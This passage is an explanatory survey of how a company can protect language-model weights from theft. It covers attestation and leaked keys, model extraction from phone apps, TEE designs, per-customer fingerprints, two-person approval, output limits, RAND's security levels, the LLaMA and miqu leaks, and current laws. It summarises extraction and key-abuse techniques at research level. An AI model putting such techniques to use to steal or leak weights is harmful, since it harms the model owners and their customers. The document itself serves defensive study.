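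The company can instead keep a list of processors it has enrolled and accept only those. Chuang and colleagues describe such a list, limited to processors known to be in secure places. If an attacker extracts a key from a server at home, the key can sign reports only as that server, which isn't on the list. After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects adopted this approach or a location check.

Someone still has to compile the list of legitimate processors' identifiers, and participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a verifier would learn them. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying evidence to a known data centre. The company in the example could send someone to read the identifier from the hospital's server at enrolment.

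Location needs a separate check because, as Alpay and Alpay point out, NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a GPU is. Their timing method can provide one, but an attacker with a leaked key and a computer in the right city could pass both the attestation and the location check unless the company also limits which processors it accepts.

A list of approved servers doesn't stop the hospital's technician, because the hospital's server is on it. If the technician extracted that server's key, the forged reports would carry an approved name. The company could keep the server in a guarded data centre and give the hospital remote access, but patient records would then have to leave the hospital, which it has refused to allow. If the server stays in the hospital's machine room, the company could fit seals and alarms to the case and inspect them, which would make tampering riskier but not impossible.

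The company can also limit what one compromised server exposes. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network in which every participating server held the same master key. They extracted a key from one server and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. Encrypting each model and adapter with a different key would prevent a loss on that scale, because the hospital's server would receive keys only for what it was licensed to run. But it would not protect the model the hospital runs, because every customer's copy has the same weights.

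## Models delivered to phones and other devices the user controls

A phone's owner can tamper with it at home, with as much time as they like, while a technician tampering with the hospital's server has to do it in a room where colleagues might notice. Suppose the company also makes a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, for doctors to run on their own phones when they have no connection. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 8 gigabytes. Every licensed doctor is entitled to download it, and any of them could leak it.

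### How an app gets its model

Some developers pack the model into the app itself, so anyone who installs the app from the app store gets the model, and the developer's server has no request to check. Other models come with the operating system. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports that Apple devices ship with hundreds of models for tasks such as sorting text messages and analysing photos. The researchers collected models from firmware images, the signed archives that install the operating system. Tying a download to one phone would not protect these models, because every phone of the same type gets the same files.

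The company has more control if the app downloads the model after installation:

1. The doctor logs in, and the app asks the company's server for the model.
2. The server replies with a fresh random number.
3. The app obtains a signed statement about itself and the phone that covers the random number.
4. The server verifies the statement and checks that the doctor's licence includes the model.
5. The server sends the file.

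If the server instead sends a pre-signed link in the last step, the link should expire within minutes, because anyone else who gets it could skip the check.

### What each check proves

Apple's service for the third step is App Attest. The app creates a key pair in the phone's secure hardware, and Apple certifies the public key. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) explains that this certification identifies the genuine app as well as the key. The app can sign later requests with the same key pair, so Apple doesn't have to certify each one.

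Google's Play Integrity gives the server a signed verdict on the app and the phone. According to *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (Khinda, 2026), the verdict shows that a request comes from a genuine, unmodified copy of the app. Play Integrity requires Google's Play software, which some phones lack. The check takes at least a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for an 8-gigabyte download.

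The strongest Play Integrity verdict relies on Android key attestation, which apps can also use directly, as GrapheneOS's *attestation compatibility guide* explains. The phone's hardware creates a key and supplies a chain of certificates for it. *Aegon* (2026) describes the version with the highest assurance, StrongBox, which keeps the key in a separate tamper-resistant chip. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the server must do the usual checks on the certificate chain and then read the description of the key and the phone. If several certificates contain one, the server must use the description in the certificate nearest the root, since the phone's owner could have added the others.

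| Check | Who vouches for the result | What a valid result shows |
|---|---|---|
| App Attest | Apple | The company's app holds a key in the hardware of an Apple device |
| Play Integrity | Google | The app is unmodified and the phone passed Google's tests |
| Android key attestation | The phone's secure hardware, through a chain of certificates | The key is in secure hardware, on a phone with the stated software |

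None of these results shows what the owner will do with the file. As on the hospital's server, someone who controls the operating system may be able to use a key without extracting it. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, first posted in 2019, acknowledges this limit. Android can require the user to press a button before the hardware uses a key, which helps against hidden malware but not against an owner who wants to steal the file, since the owner can press the button.

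Key attestation is also rare. *KeyDroid* (2025) analyzed Android apps and found that they requested attestation for only 0.98% of the keys they created. An earlier scan, in January 2021, found that only five of 112,886 apps used it. Key attestation arrived with Android 7.0, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), and Android 8.0 added the option of attesting a phone's serial number, so that the hardware signs a number that anyone could otherwise type in.

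### Leaked attestation keys

Phone makers used to install the private keys for attestation at the factory. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that if a maker or supplier handles these keys in readable form, someone can copy them to other devices, whose attestations then look valid until the key is revoked. A doctor with such a key could run altered software on a phone and still present an attestation that the software is unaltered.

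Guardsquare (2026), a company that sells app protection, describes how leaked keys circulate in forums and chat groups. Once somebody finds a key in public, vendors and Google add it to their revocation lists, and attackers move on to another.

Google's remedy is Remote Key Provisioning. The factory records only the public half of a key that the phone holds, and Google later sends the phone short-lived certificates over the internet. Bires (2022), a Google engineer, announced it as optional in Android 12 and required in Android 13. A-SIT Plus dates the requirement to Android 15, so it seems to have been postponed.

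Phones that use the new system switched to a new root certificate on 10 April 2026, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*. The company's server has to trust the new root, or it will reject those phones. Accepting only the new root would probably exclude most leaked factory keys, but doctors with older phones would lose access.

For a known group of users, it is safer to enrol each phone and accept only the enrolled phones' keys, much as the company can do with the hospital's processor. GrapheneOS recommends this kind of pairing. Pairing makes keys leaked from other phones useless, but a doctor with an enrolled phone would still pass the check.

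### How well apps have protected their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app stores and found that 41% of the apps with models did nothing to protect them. Others protected them poorly, for example by using the same encrypted model in several apps. The researchers easily recovered some encrypted models.

In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the same detection tool to about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, but only about 3,000 were unique, because many apps contain the same files. The unprotected share was 48.81% when counting every copy and 33.83% when counting each unique model once, so the most widely copied models were less likely to be protected. Some of the unprotected models were probably free ones that nobody needed to protect, so these percentages don't measure how much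 valuable work was exposed.

Nayan and colleagues also tried to recover ten encrypted models from the memory of running apps, and failed every time. This is weaker evidence for encryption than it seems, because some apps wouldn't run with the researchers' tool and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. Those account requirements would not stop a rightful user, such as a doctor, who already has the account.

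Another research tool, DeMistify, was far more successful. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it got the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%) to work outside their intended use. It reused the parts of each app that run the model, which got it past restrictions such as licence checks. The figure covers only the apps tested, so it doesn't show what share of all models on phones could be stolen.

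Large companies' models are vulnerable too. In 2025, researchers showed that someone could extract the model from SafetyCore, an Android system service that detects sensitive images, and alter it so that the detection no longer worked.

Two 2026 reviews help interpret these older studies, though neither includes a new count of apps. In the May review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found only five defences specific to large language models, all from 2024 or 2025, so most of the evidence comes from smaller networks. In the July review, *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues distinguish attacks on someone else's phone from attacks on one's own. It is hard to spy on a model running on a stranger's phone, but people can study an app on their own phone with whatever tools they like.

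Huang and colleagues also point out that a phone's owner can alter the code of an authorisation check that runs on the phone. One defence with this weakness, MMGuard, ties a model to one app's signature so that a copied model gives poor answers elsewhere. It worked with 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up. Disguising the weights has a similar limit, because the phone must undo the disguise in some form to calculate the right answers. With one such method, DynaMO, an attack recovered 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%.

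### A token that any app could present

Some phones now run one model that many apps share, and the service that runs it has to know which app is calling. Khinda examined a method that some Android services use to identify the caller. The calling app hands over a token issued by the operating system, and the service reads the name of the app that created it. No app can forge that name, but the service doesn't check whether the app presenting the token is the one that created it. The token is therefore a bearer credential, and any app that obtains it can pass as its creator.

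Khinda tested this on a Pixel 7 phone with a mock service, a mock partner app and an impostor app. The impostor presented copies of the partner's token 50 times, and the service accepted the impostor as the partner every time. A second version of the service used the operating system to identify the calling app, checked that app's signing certificate and looked it up in a list of partners. This version rejected all 50 attempts, and the checks on the phone took less than a millisecond.

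The experiment involved no AI model. WhatsApp had used the weaker check in a login feature that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, planned to retire in April 2026. Khinda did not count how many other products rely on the check. For AI on phones, Khinda only warns that an impostor might extract a model or use up a partner's quota if other companies build shared AI services with this check. AICore, which gives apps access to Google's Gemini Nano model, uses a list of approved apps kept by the system instead of this check.

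The better check also depends on the operating system reporting the caller correctly. It would stop a malicious app on a doctor's phone, but a doctor who controls the operating system could make the system report any caller.

### Keeping the weights in the phone's TEE

The company needs a part of the phone that the owner can't read. Many phones have a TEE called Arm TrustZone, which divides the phone into a "normal world" for Android and its apps and a "secure world" for a few trusted programs. Huang and colleagues describe a design called Offline Model Guard, which checks the protected area by attestation before sending it an encrypted model, and decrypts the model only there. This is much like the key release described earlier for servers.

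TrustZone normally runs small programs, so a language model is a poor fit. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the same size as the doctors' model. Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes would take up at least a third of an ordinary phone's memory. Loading the model only when needed, and preparing the secure world to run it, added 11.6 seconds before the first word of an answer. The secure world also couldn't use the phone's AI chip, and without it the model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

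TZ-LLM reduces the wait by loading and decrypting the weights in the order the model uses them, so the first layers can run while later ones are still loading. It also lets the two worlds take turns using the AI chip. The secure world contains only the part of the chip's control software that handles secure jobs, about 1,000 lines of code.

Wang and colleagues compared this with an unprotected version on an Orange Pi, a small development board. Depending on the model and task, the first token took on average 5.2 to 28.3% longer to appear, and the rest of the answer came 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. A doctor would probably accept those delays.

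But the design doesn't cover physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone leaves unencrypted and a phone's owner can reach by opening the device. An earlier system, GuardiaNN, keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only inside the processor chip. Phones also have no widely adopted software for running models in a TEE, according to Huang and colleagues, so an app developer can't simply switch this protection on.

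#### Protecting only part of the model

Other designs do most of the calculation outside the TEE, where the phone's fast chips are available, and keep only a secret inside. TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, both made for language models, shuffle the weights. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. The company chooses a secret shuffle *P* and stores the weights as *W*′ = *WP*ᵀ, where *P*ᵀ reverses the shuffle. If the TEE shuffles the input in the same way, the two shuffles cancel out:

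*W*′(*Px*) = *WP*ᵀ*Px* = *Wx*.

Someone who copies *W*′ without knowing *P* gets *WP*ᵀ*x*, which is the wrong answer. CoreGuard also passes the correct order from one layer to the next, so the model needs fewer calls to the TEE.

This method also locks a model to a secret, which the TEE protects. Its weakness is that much of the model may already be public. Companies often make a specialised model by fine-tuning a free one, which leaves many of the weights close to their original values. The ArrowMatch attack recovered private weights by comparing the disguised ones with the public model. It worked against several lightweight disguises of this general type, and TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard may be vulnerable too, since they also leave disguised weights outside the TEE.

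ArrowCloak, a stronger disguise proposed by the ArrowMatch researchers, improved protection by a factor of 6.5 in their tests, but a model using it took 46% longer to run than a partly protected model with no disguise. Wang and colleagues also object that many partial designs don't work with weights rounded to fewer bits. The doctors' model needs that rounding to fit on a phone, so protecting the whole model looks like the better choice if the phone supports it.

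### Devices that the company prepares itself

People usually buy a phone before the company has any contact with it, but a company that supplies the device itself can install a secret key before delivering it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for machines such as robots. The company permanently writes a secret into the processor's fuses, where only the TEE can read it. The TEE uses the secret to derive the key that decrypts the model, so the device never has to contact a server.

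The model runs as WebAssembly, a portable program format, so developers don't have to rewrite their code for the TEE. An image-recognition model took about 6% longer to run inside the TEE than outside. Both runs used WebAssembly, and ordinary code outside the TEE took only half as long. In separate benchmarks, WebAssembly was 22% slower than code written specially for the TEE. The system can't use a graphics chip or run several threads at once, and the test model was only about 14 megabytes, so the system is far from being able to run the doctors' model.

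Vandenberghe and colleagues assume that nobody interferes or listens in while the company installs the key. A dishonest worker who copied the key then could decrypt the model later, and the device would show no sign of it. They also exclude invasive physical attacks, including the attacks on server memory described earlier.

If a device works offline, the company also can't withhold the key when a contract ends, because the device already has it. That might be acceptable for a scanner in a clinic with no internet connection, because the company could collect the scanner then.

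### What a check before download is worth

If the company checks the account and phone before each download, a thief needs a licensed account and either a phone that passes or a leaked attestation key. Without that check, anyone who learned the model's web address could download it with a short script. The company can also limit each phone to a few downloads and suspend an account that suddenly appears on many phones. These measures stop most outsiders and make bulk copying harder.

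They do much less against licensed users, because one dishonest user is enough. Suppose that *N* people have the model and that each independently has a probability *p* of extracting and leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.4% for a hospital with 400 doctors and 63% for an app with 100,000 users. A TEE that made extraction ten times less likely would reduce the app's figure to about 10%, but that figure would return to 63% if the app grew to a million users.

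Watermarking would not prevent the leak, but it could provide evidence of the theft. Huang and colleagues describe a tool called THEMIS that marked the models in 327 of 403 apps. A thief may be able to disrupt the mark by converting the stolen model to another format.

The company should therefore put a model on customers' phones only if it could accept that model leaking. It can give the doctors the small model to use offline, and answer harder questions with a larger model on a server they can't open.

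## Staff, customers and the rules AI companies set for themselves

Far fewer people can leak the company's 140-gigabyte model than the small model on doctors' phones. They are mainly the hospital's technicians and some of the company's own engineers. Identity checks don't stop them, because their requests are genuine, so the company has to limit how much one person can copy and find a way to trace a leaked copy.

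### LLaMA and miqu

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion weights, to researchers whose applications it approved. At 16 bits per weight, that version takes up 130 gigabytes, slightly less than the hospital's model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a letter to Meta that the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (US Senate, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the model had leaked to the message board 4chan and that Meta would continue its open research practices.

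A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people "have tried to circumvent the approval process". The leaker may therefore have been an approved researcher or someone who got access by deceiving Meta.

The origin of the miqu leak is clearer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reports that people soon suspected it came from Mistral, partly because it used Mistral's prompt format. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy was quantised, with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand there that the files be removed.

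### What stronger identity checks would have changed

Mistral had given its customer the model on purpose. A certificate on the customer's server or a key locked in a chip would have confirmed that the download was legitimate, but the employee could still have posted the files afterwards.

For LLaMA, the answer depends on how the leaker got the files. If the leaker applied under false pretences, the weak point was enrolment, and Meta needed to check applicants more carefully. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. If the leaker was a genuine researcher, better vetting might have helped a little, but a stronger login would not have.

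Key release would probably have made more difference to miqu than to LLaMA. Mistral's customer may have needed only to run the model, which a protected virtual machine can do without showing anyone the weights. Many of LLaMA's users wanted to study and modify the weights, so they needed a readable copy. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment that Meta provided. That would have suited only some of the researchers' work.

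### Marking each customer's copy

A download log lists everyone who received a model, but if all the copies are identical, it can't show whose copy leaked. The company can solve this by giving each customer a slightly different copy.

One method is to train secret questions and answers into the model. Suppose the company picks 20 nonsense questions for the hospital and trains the hospital's copy to answer each with a particular unlikely word. The clinic's copy gets a different set. When a stolen model turns up online, the company asks it every customer's questions. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected word each time, the chance that it gets at least five of the hospital's 20 right is

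P = Σ (*k* = 5 to 20) C(20, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(20 − *k*) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 1 in 65 billion. The company could therefore still identify the hospital's copy if a thief had erased 15 of the 20 marks.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, use fingerprints in a system for distributing models that people run on their own machines. They call this "next-day security" because the owner detects misuse after it has happened. They note that a user could delete a licence check from the model's software, as with the checks on phones. They also prove that no scheme of this kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries.

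Marks can also fail. Cheng and colleagues list making marks survive further training as an open problem. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes fine-tuning, distillation and the removal of file labels among the ways to erase evidence of a model's origin. Two dishonest customers could also look for the marks by comparing their copies. A mark in the model's behaviour should be harder to find this way than one hidden in a few weights, but the company would have to test that.

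Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model had a watermark. VentureBeat doesn't report whether Mistral used it to identify the customer. Even a perfect watermark identifies only the copy. If the hospital's copy appeared online, the culprit could be any of its technicians or an intruder who had stolen it from them.

Marking works mainly as a deterrent. Suppose a leaker would gain *G*, has a probability *q* of being caught, and would then lose *F*. A leaker who weighs up the risks will hold back if

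*q* × *F* > *G*.

A good mark raises *q*, and the hospital's contract makes *F* large. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users put up collateral, which would raise *F* further. But the miqu leaker seems to have acted out of enthusiasm, and a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a contract.

Marking also creates some work for the company. Each customer's files have different hashes, so each customer needs a separate signed list of them. With a hundred customers, the company would also have to either store 14 terabytes of nearly identical weights or mark each copy just before sending it.

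### Approval by two people

The company's own engineers are in one respect a greater danger than its customers, because they may be able to reach every model. RAND suggests limiting how many people have access to the weights. At the third of its five security levels, at most 20 people can copy them, and at most 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network. Making a full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

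Requiring a second person makes theft much less likely. Suppose that 20 employees can copy the model and that each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal it. If one person can act alone, the chance that at least one of them is willing is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2.0%.

If two have to cooperate, the chance that at least two are willing is

1 − 0.999²⁰ − 20 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.019%,

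which is about a hundred times lower. The real benefit is smaller, because a thief can deceive a busy colleague who approves requests without reading them.

Two-person approval also depends on identity binding. If the approvers use passwords, one employee who learns a colleague's password can give both approvals. In the running example, a release manager and a security officer could each sign, with their own hardware key, a statement containing the model's hash, the name on the hospital's certificate and an expiry date. The download server would send the files only if both signatures were valid and came from different people.

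An intruder might still take over two employees' computers in one night and use both. RAND's fourth level therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the software that controls access to the weights, so that others have time to notice it. RAND also warns that the approval system must have no bypass, such as a button that forces a change through.

The company can also build the rule into the encryption. If *K* is the key to the weights, the company can pick a random number *A* of the same length, compute *B* = *K* ⊕ *A* (where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ), and delete *K*. One person keeps *A* and another keeps *B*. Neither can learn anything about *K* from their own number, but together they can recover it by computing *A* ⊕ *B*.

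### Narrow interfaces and download monitoring

RAND suggests several kinds of copy-resistant interface for staff who don't need the model's weight files. The simplest accepts text and returns text. For researchers who train the model further, RAND describes an interface that passes numbers into and out of the model's outer layers but never reveals the weights between them.

Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. A function that returns only one weight per call can still expose a whole model, because an engineer can call it 70 billion times. RAND also describes an interface that lets researchers choose the formula that scores the model's output during training. An engineer could choose formulas whose results reveal the weights. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging and studying models provide full access to the weights, so a company that adopted these rules would have to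 replace some of its software.

The company needs to monitor whatever access remains. Zhang and colleagues list "insider or misconfigured artifact access" as one route to model theft. They recommend logging every change to a company's model registry, the store from which its machines fetch models, and raising an alarm if a change doesn't come from an approved account. This is meant to catch somebody replacing a model with a doctored one. A thief can copy the files without changing them, so the company also has to log downloads.

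The hospital normally downloads each version once, so a second complete download within a month could trigger a phone call. An engineer's account that reads all thirty weight files of a model it has never used should get a faster response. RAND also suggests leaving a fake set of weights on a poorly protected server and raising an alarm if anyone opens it, though it reports that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

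People sometimes notice warning signs that software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40% of the cases, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

### Limits on outbound transfer

A thief also has to move the files out of the building. The time this takes is

*t* = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

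At 1 gigabit per second, copying the hospital's model would take 8 × 140 billion ÷ 1 billion = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The table shows the effect of slower connections. It includes the 4-bit version because RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight.

| Limit on outbound data | Full model (140 GB) | 4-bit version (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
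| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 5% of the full model's size per year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 40 years | 10 years |

At 10 megabits per second, a thief who started at 6 p.m. on Friday would finish copying the model at about 1 a.m. on Sunday, quite possibly before anyone looked at the logs. The thief could copy the 4-bit version overnight. A limit like this gives an alert security team time to respond, but it doesn't prevent theft on its own.

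The two slowest limits on outgoing data come from RAND's examples. At the third level, researchers may run any code on a server that holds the weights, provided that very little data leaves it. At the fourth, the company uses hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, to limit all data leaving the protected area, so that an intruder who controls the software can't remove the limit.

These limits work best for very large models. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 such accounts. Fifty colluding researchers would need 20 months to take a 1-terabyte model. They would need less than three months to take the hospital's model and about three weeks to take its 4-bit version, so the company would need a much smaller quota.

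A strict limit also restricts honest use. Five percent of 140 gigabytes is 7 gigabytes a year, or about 220 bytes per second. That is roughly 55 tokens of plain text per second across all users, which even a small chatbot service would exceed. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they didn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the sceptics' view if the model is small and has many users, but the other view if it is huge and only researchers use it.

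The hospital's own download would also exceed any of these limits. The company could keep its main copy behind the limit and send the hospital an encrypted disk by courier, releasing the key only to the hospital's server.

### Five levels of security

RAND combined these controls into five levels, based partly on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists some of their requirements.

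| Level | Attackers it should stop | Identity and access | Hardware and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second login step, such as a code by text message | Cloud data centres with guards |
| 2 | Professionals who attack easy targets | Hardware security keys for anyone who works with the weights | Encrypted weights on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and dishonest staff | Narrow interfaces, few people with access, approval by several people | Separate machines for the weights |
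| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | A 24-hour delay on changes to access software, and automatic checks on every device | Confidential computing and hardware limits on output |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters | An isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights |

RAND calls these levels a rough guide, not a complete standard. They require strong proof of identity from level 2, and most of what the higher levels add limits what people can do after proving who they are. RAND warns that level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, although they are among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

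The hospital's contract is hard to reconcile with RAND's upper security levels. Level 4 prohibits third parties from ever having access to the weights. RAND expects a level-5 company to run its models, including those on customers' premises, inside sealed devices that allow queries and limited fine-tuning but can't release the weights. In 2024, it knew of no such device. The nearest equivalent the hospital can buy is a server with confidential computing, but the physical attacks of the past two years show that it falls short of this standard.

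Experts agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some insisted that no company could protect its weights unless it cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Opinions on state-backed attackers ranged from the view that level 3 would stop them all to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the best of them.

### Work towards the highest level

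In a 2024 RAND report, lead author Nevo and colleagues wrote that security level 5 was not yet possible. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also by Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators and security officials work together on how to do this.

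*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft standard, covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It is meant to let AI companies reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

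Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves" on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers require encrypted disks. At least one specially vetted custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the protected area.

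Identity binding also applies to the chips. Every AI chip in an enclave has a permanent key from the factory, and chips must authenticate each other without relying on their host computer before they exchange data. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips fall short of this design. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory.

The draft also notes that identity checks can't stop an insider who might get the weights out by combining several operations, each of which the rules allow. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either checking whole sequences of operations in the chip's firmware or allowing only programs that someone has verified can't leak data in any combination.

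They are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about know-how and define five matching levels for it. The draft covers models that a company develops and uses internally, so it offers little guidance on a copy in a hospital.

### What AI companies say they do

The leading companies' security commitments predate this draft. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. It said they included two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth. The standard was meant to stop most attackers but not sophisticated insiders, who are the hardest case for any identity-based system.

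The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised the same year, uses RAND's scale of security levels and recommends higher levels for more dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research. Each company judges for itself when a model is capable enough for stronger security to apply.

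Outsiders have only rough estimates of how well the companies meet these commitments. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and noted that none of this was public. A later commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at about level 3, but neither estimate comes from an inspection.

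The same commentary describes a reported lapse in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. They could use the model, but the account doesn't say that they obtained its weights. It suggests that contractors need the same limits as employees.

### What the law asks

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which, according to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, means one that goes beyond best practice. They are asked to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. The code also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as keeping a register of every device that stores them and limiting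 the output of software that can read them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

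New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The company in the running example might fall outside both laws, because a 70-billion-weight model probably takes too little computing power to train to count as one of the most advanced.

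Both laws rely heavily on companies' own descriptions of their security. Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor could, for example, check a company's promise that two people approve every copy of the weights against the records on its download server.
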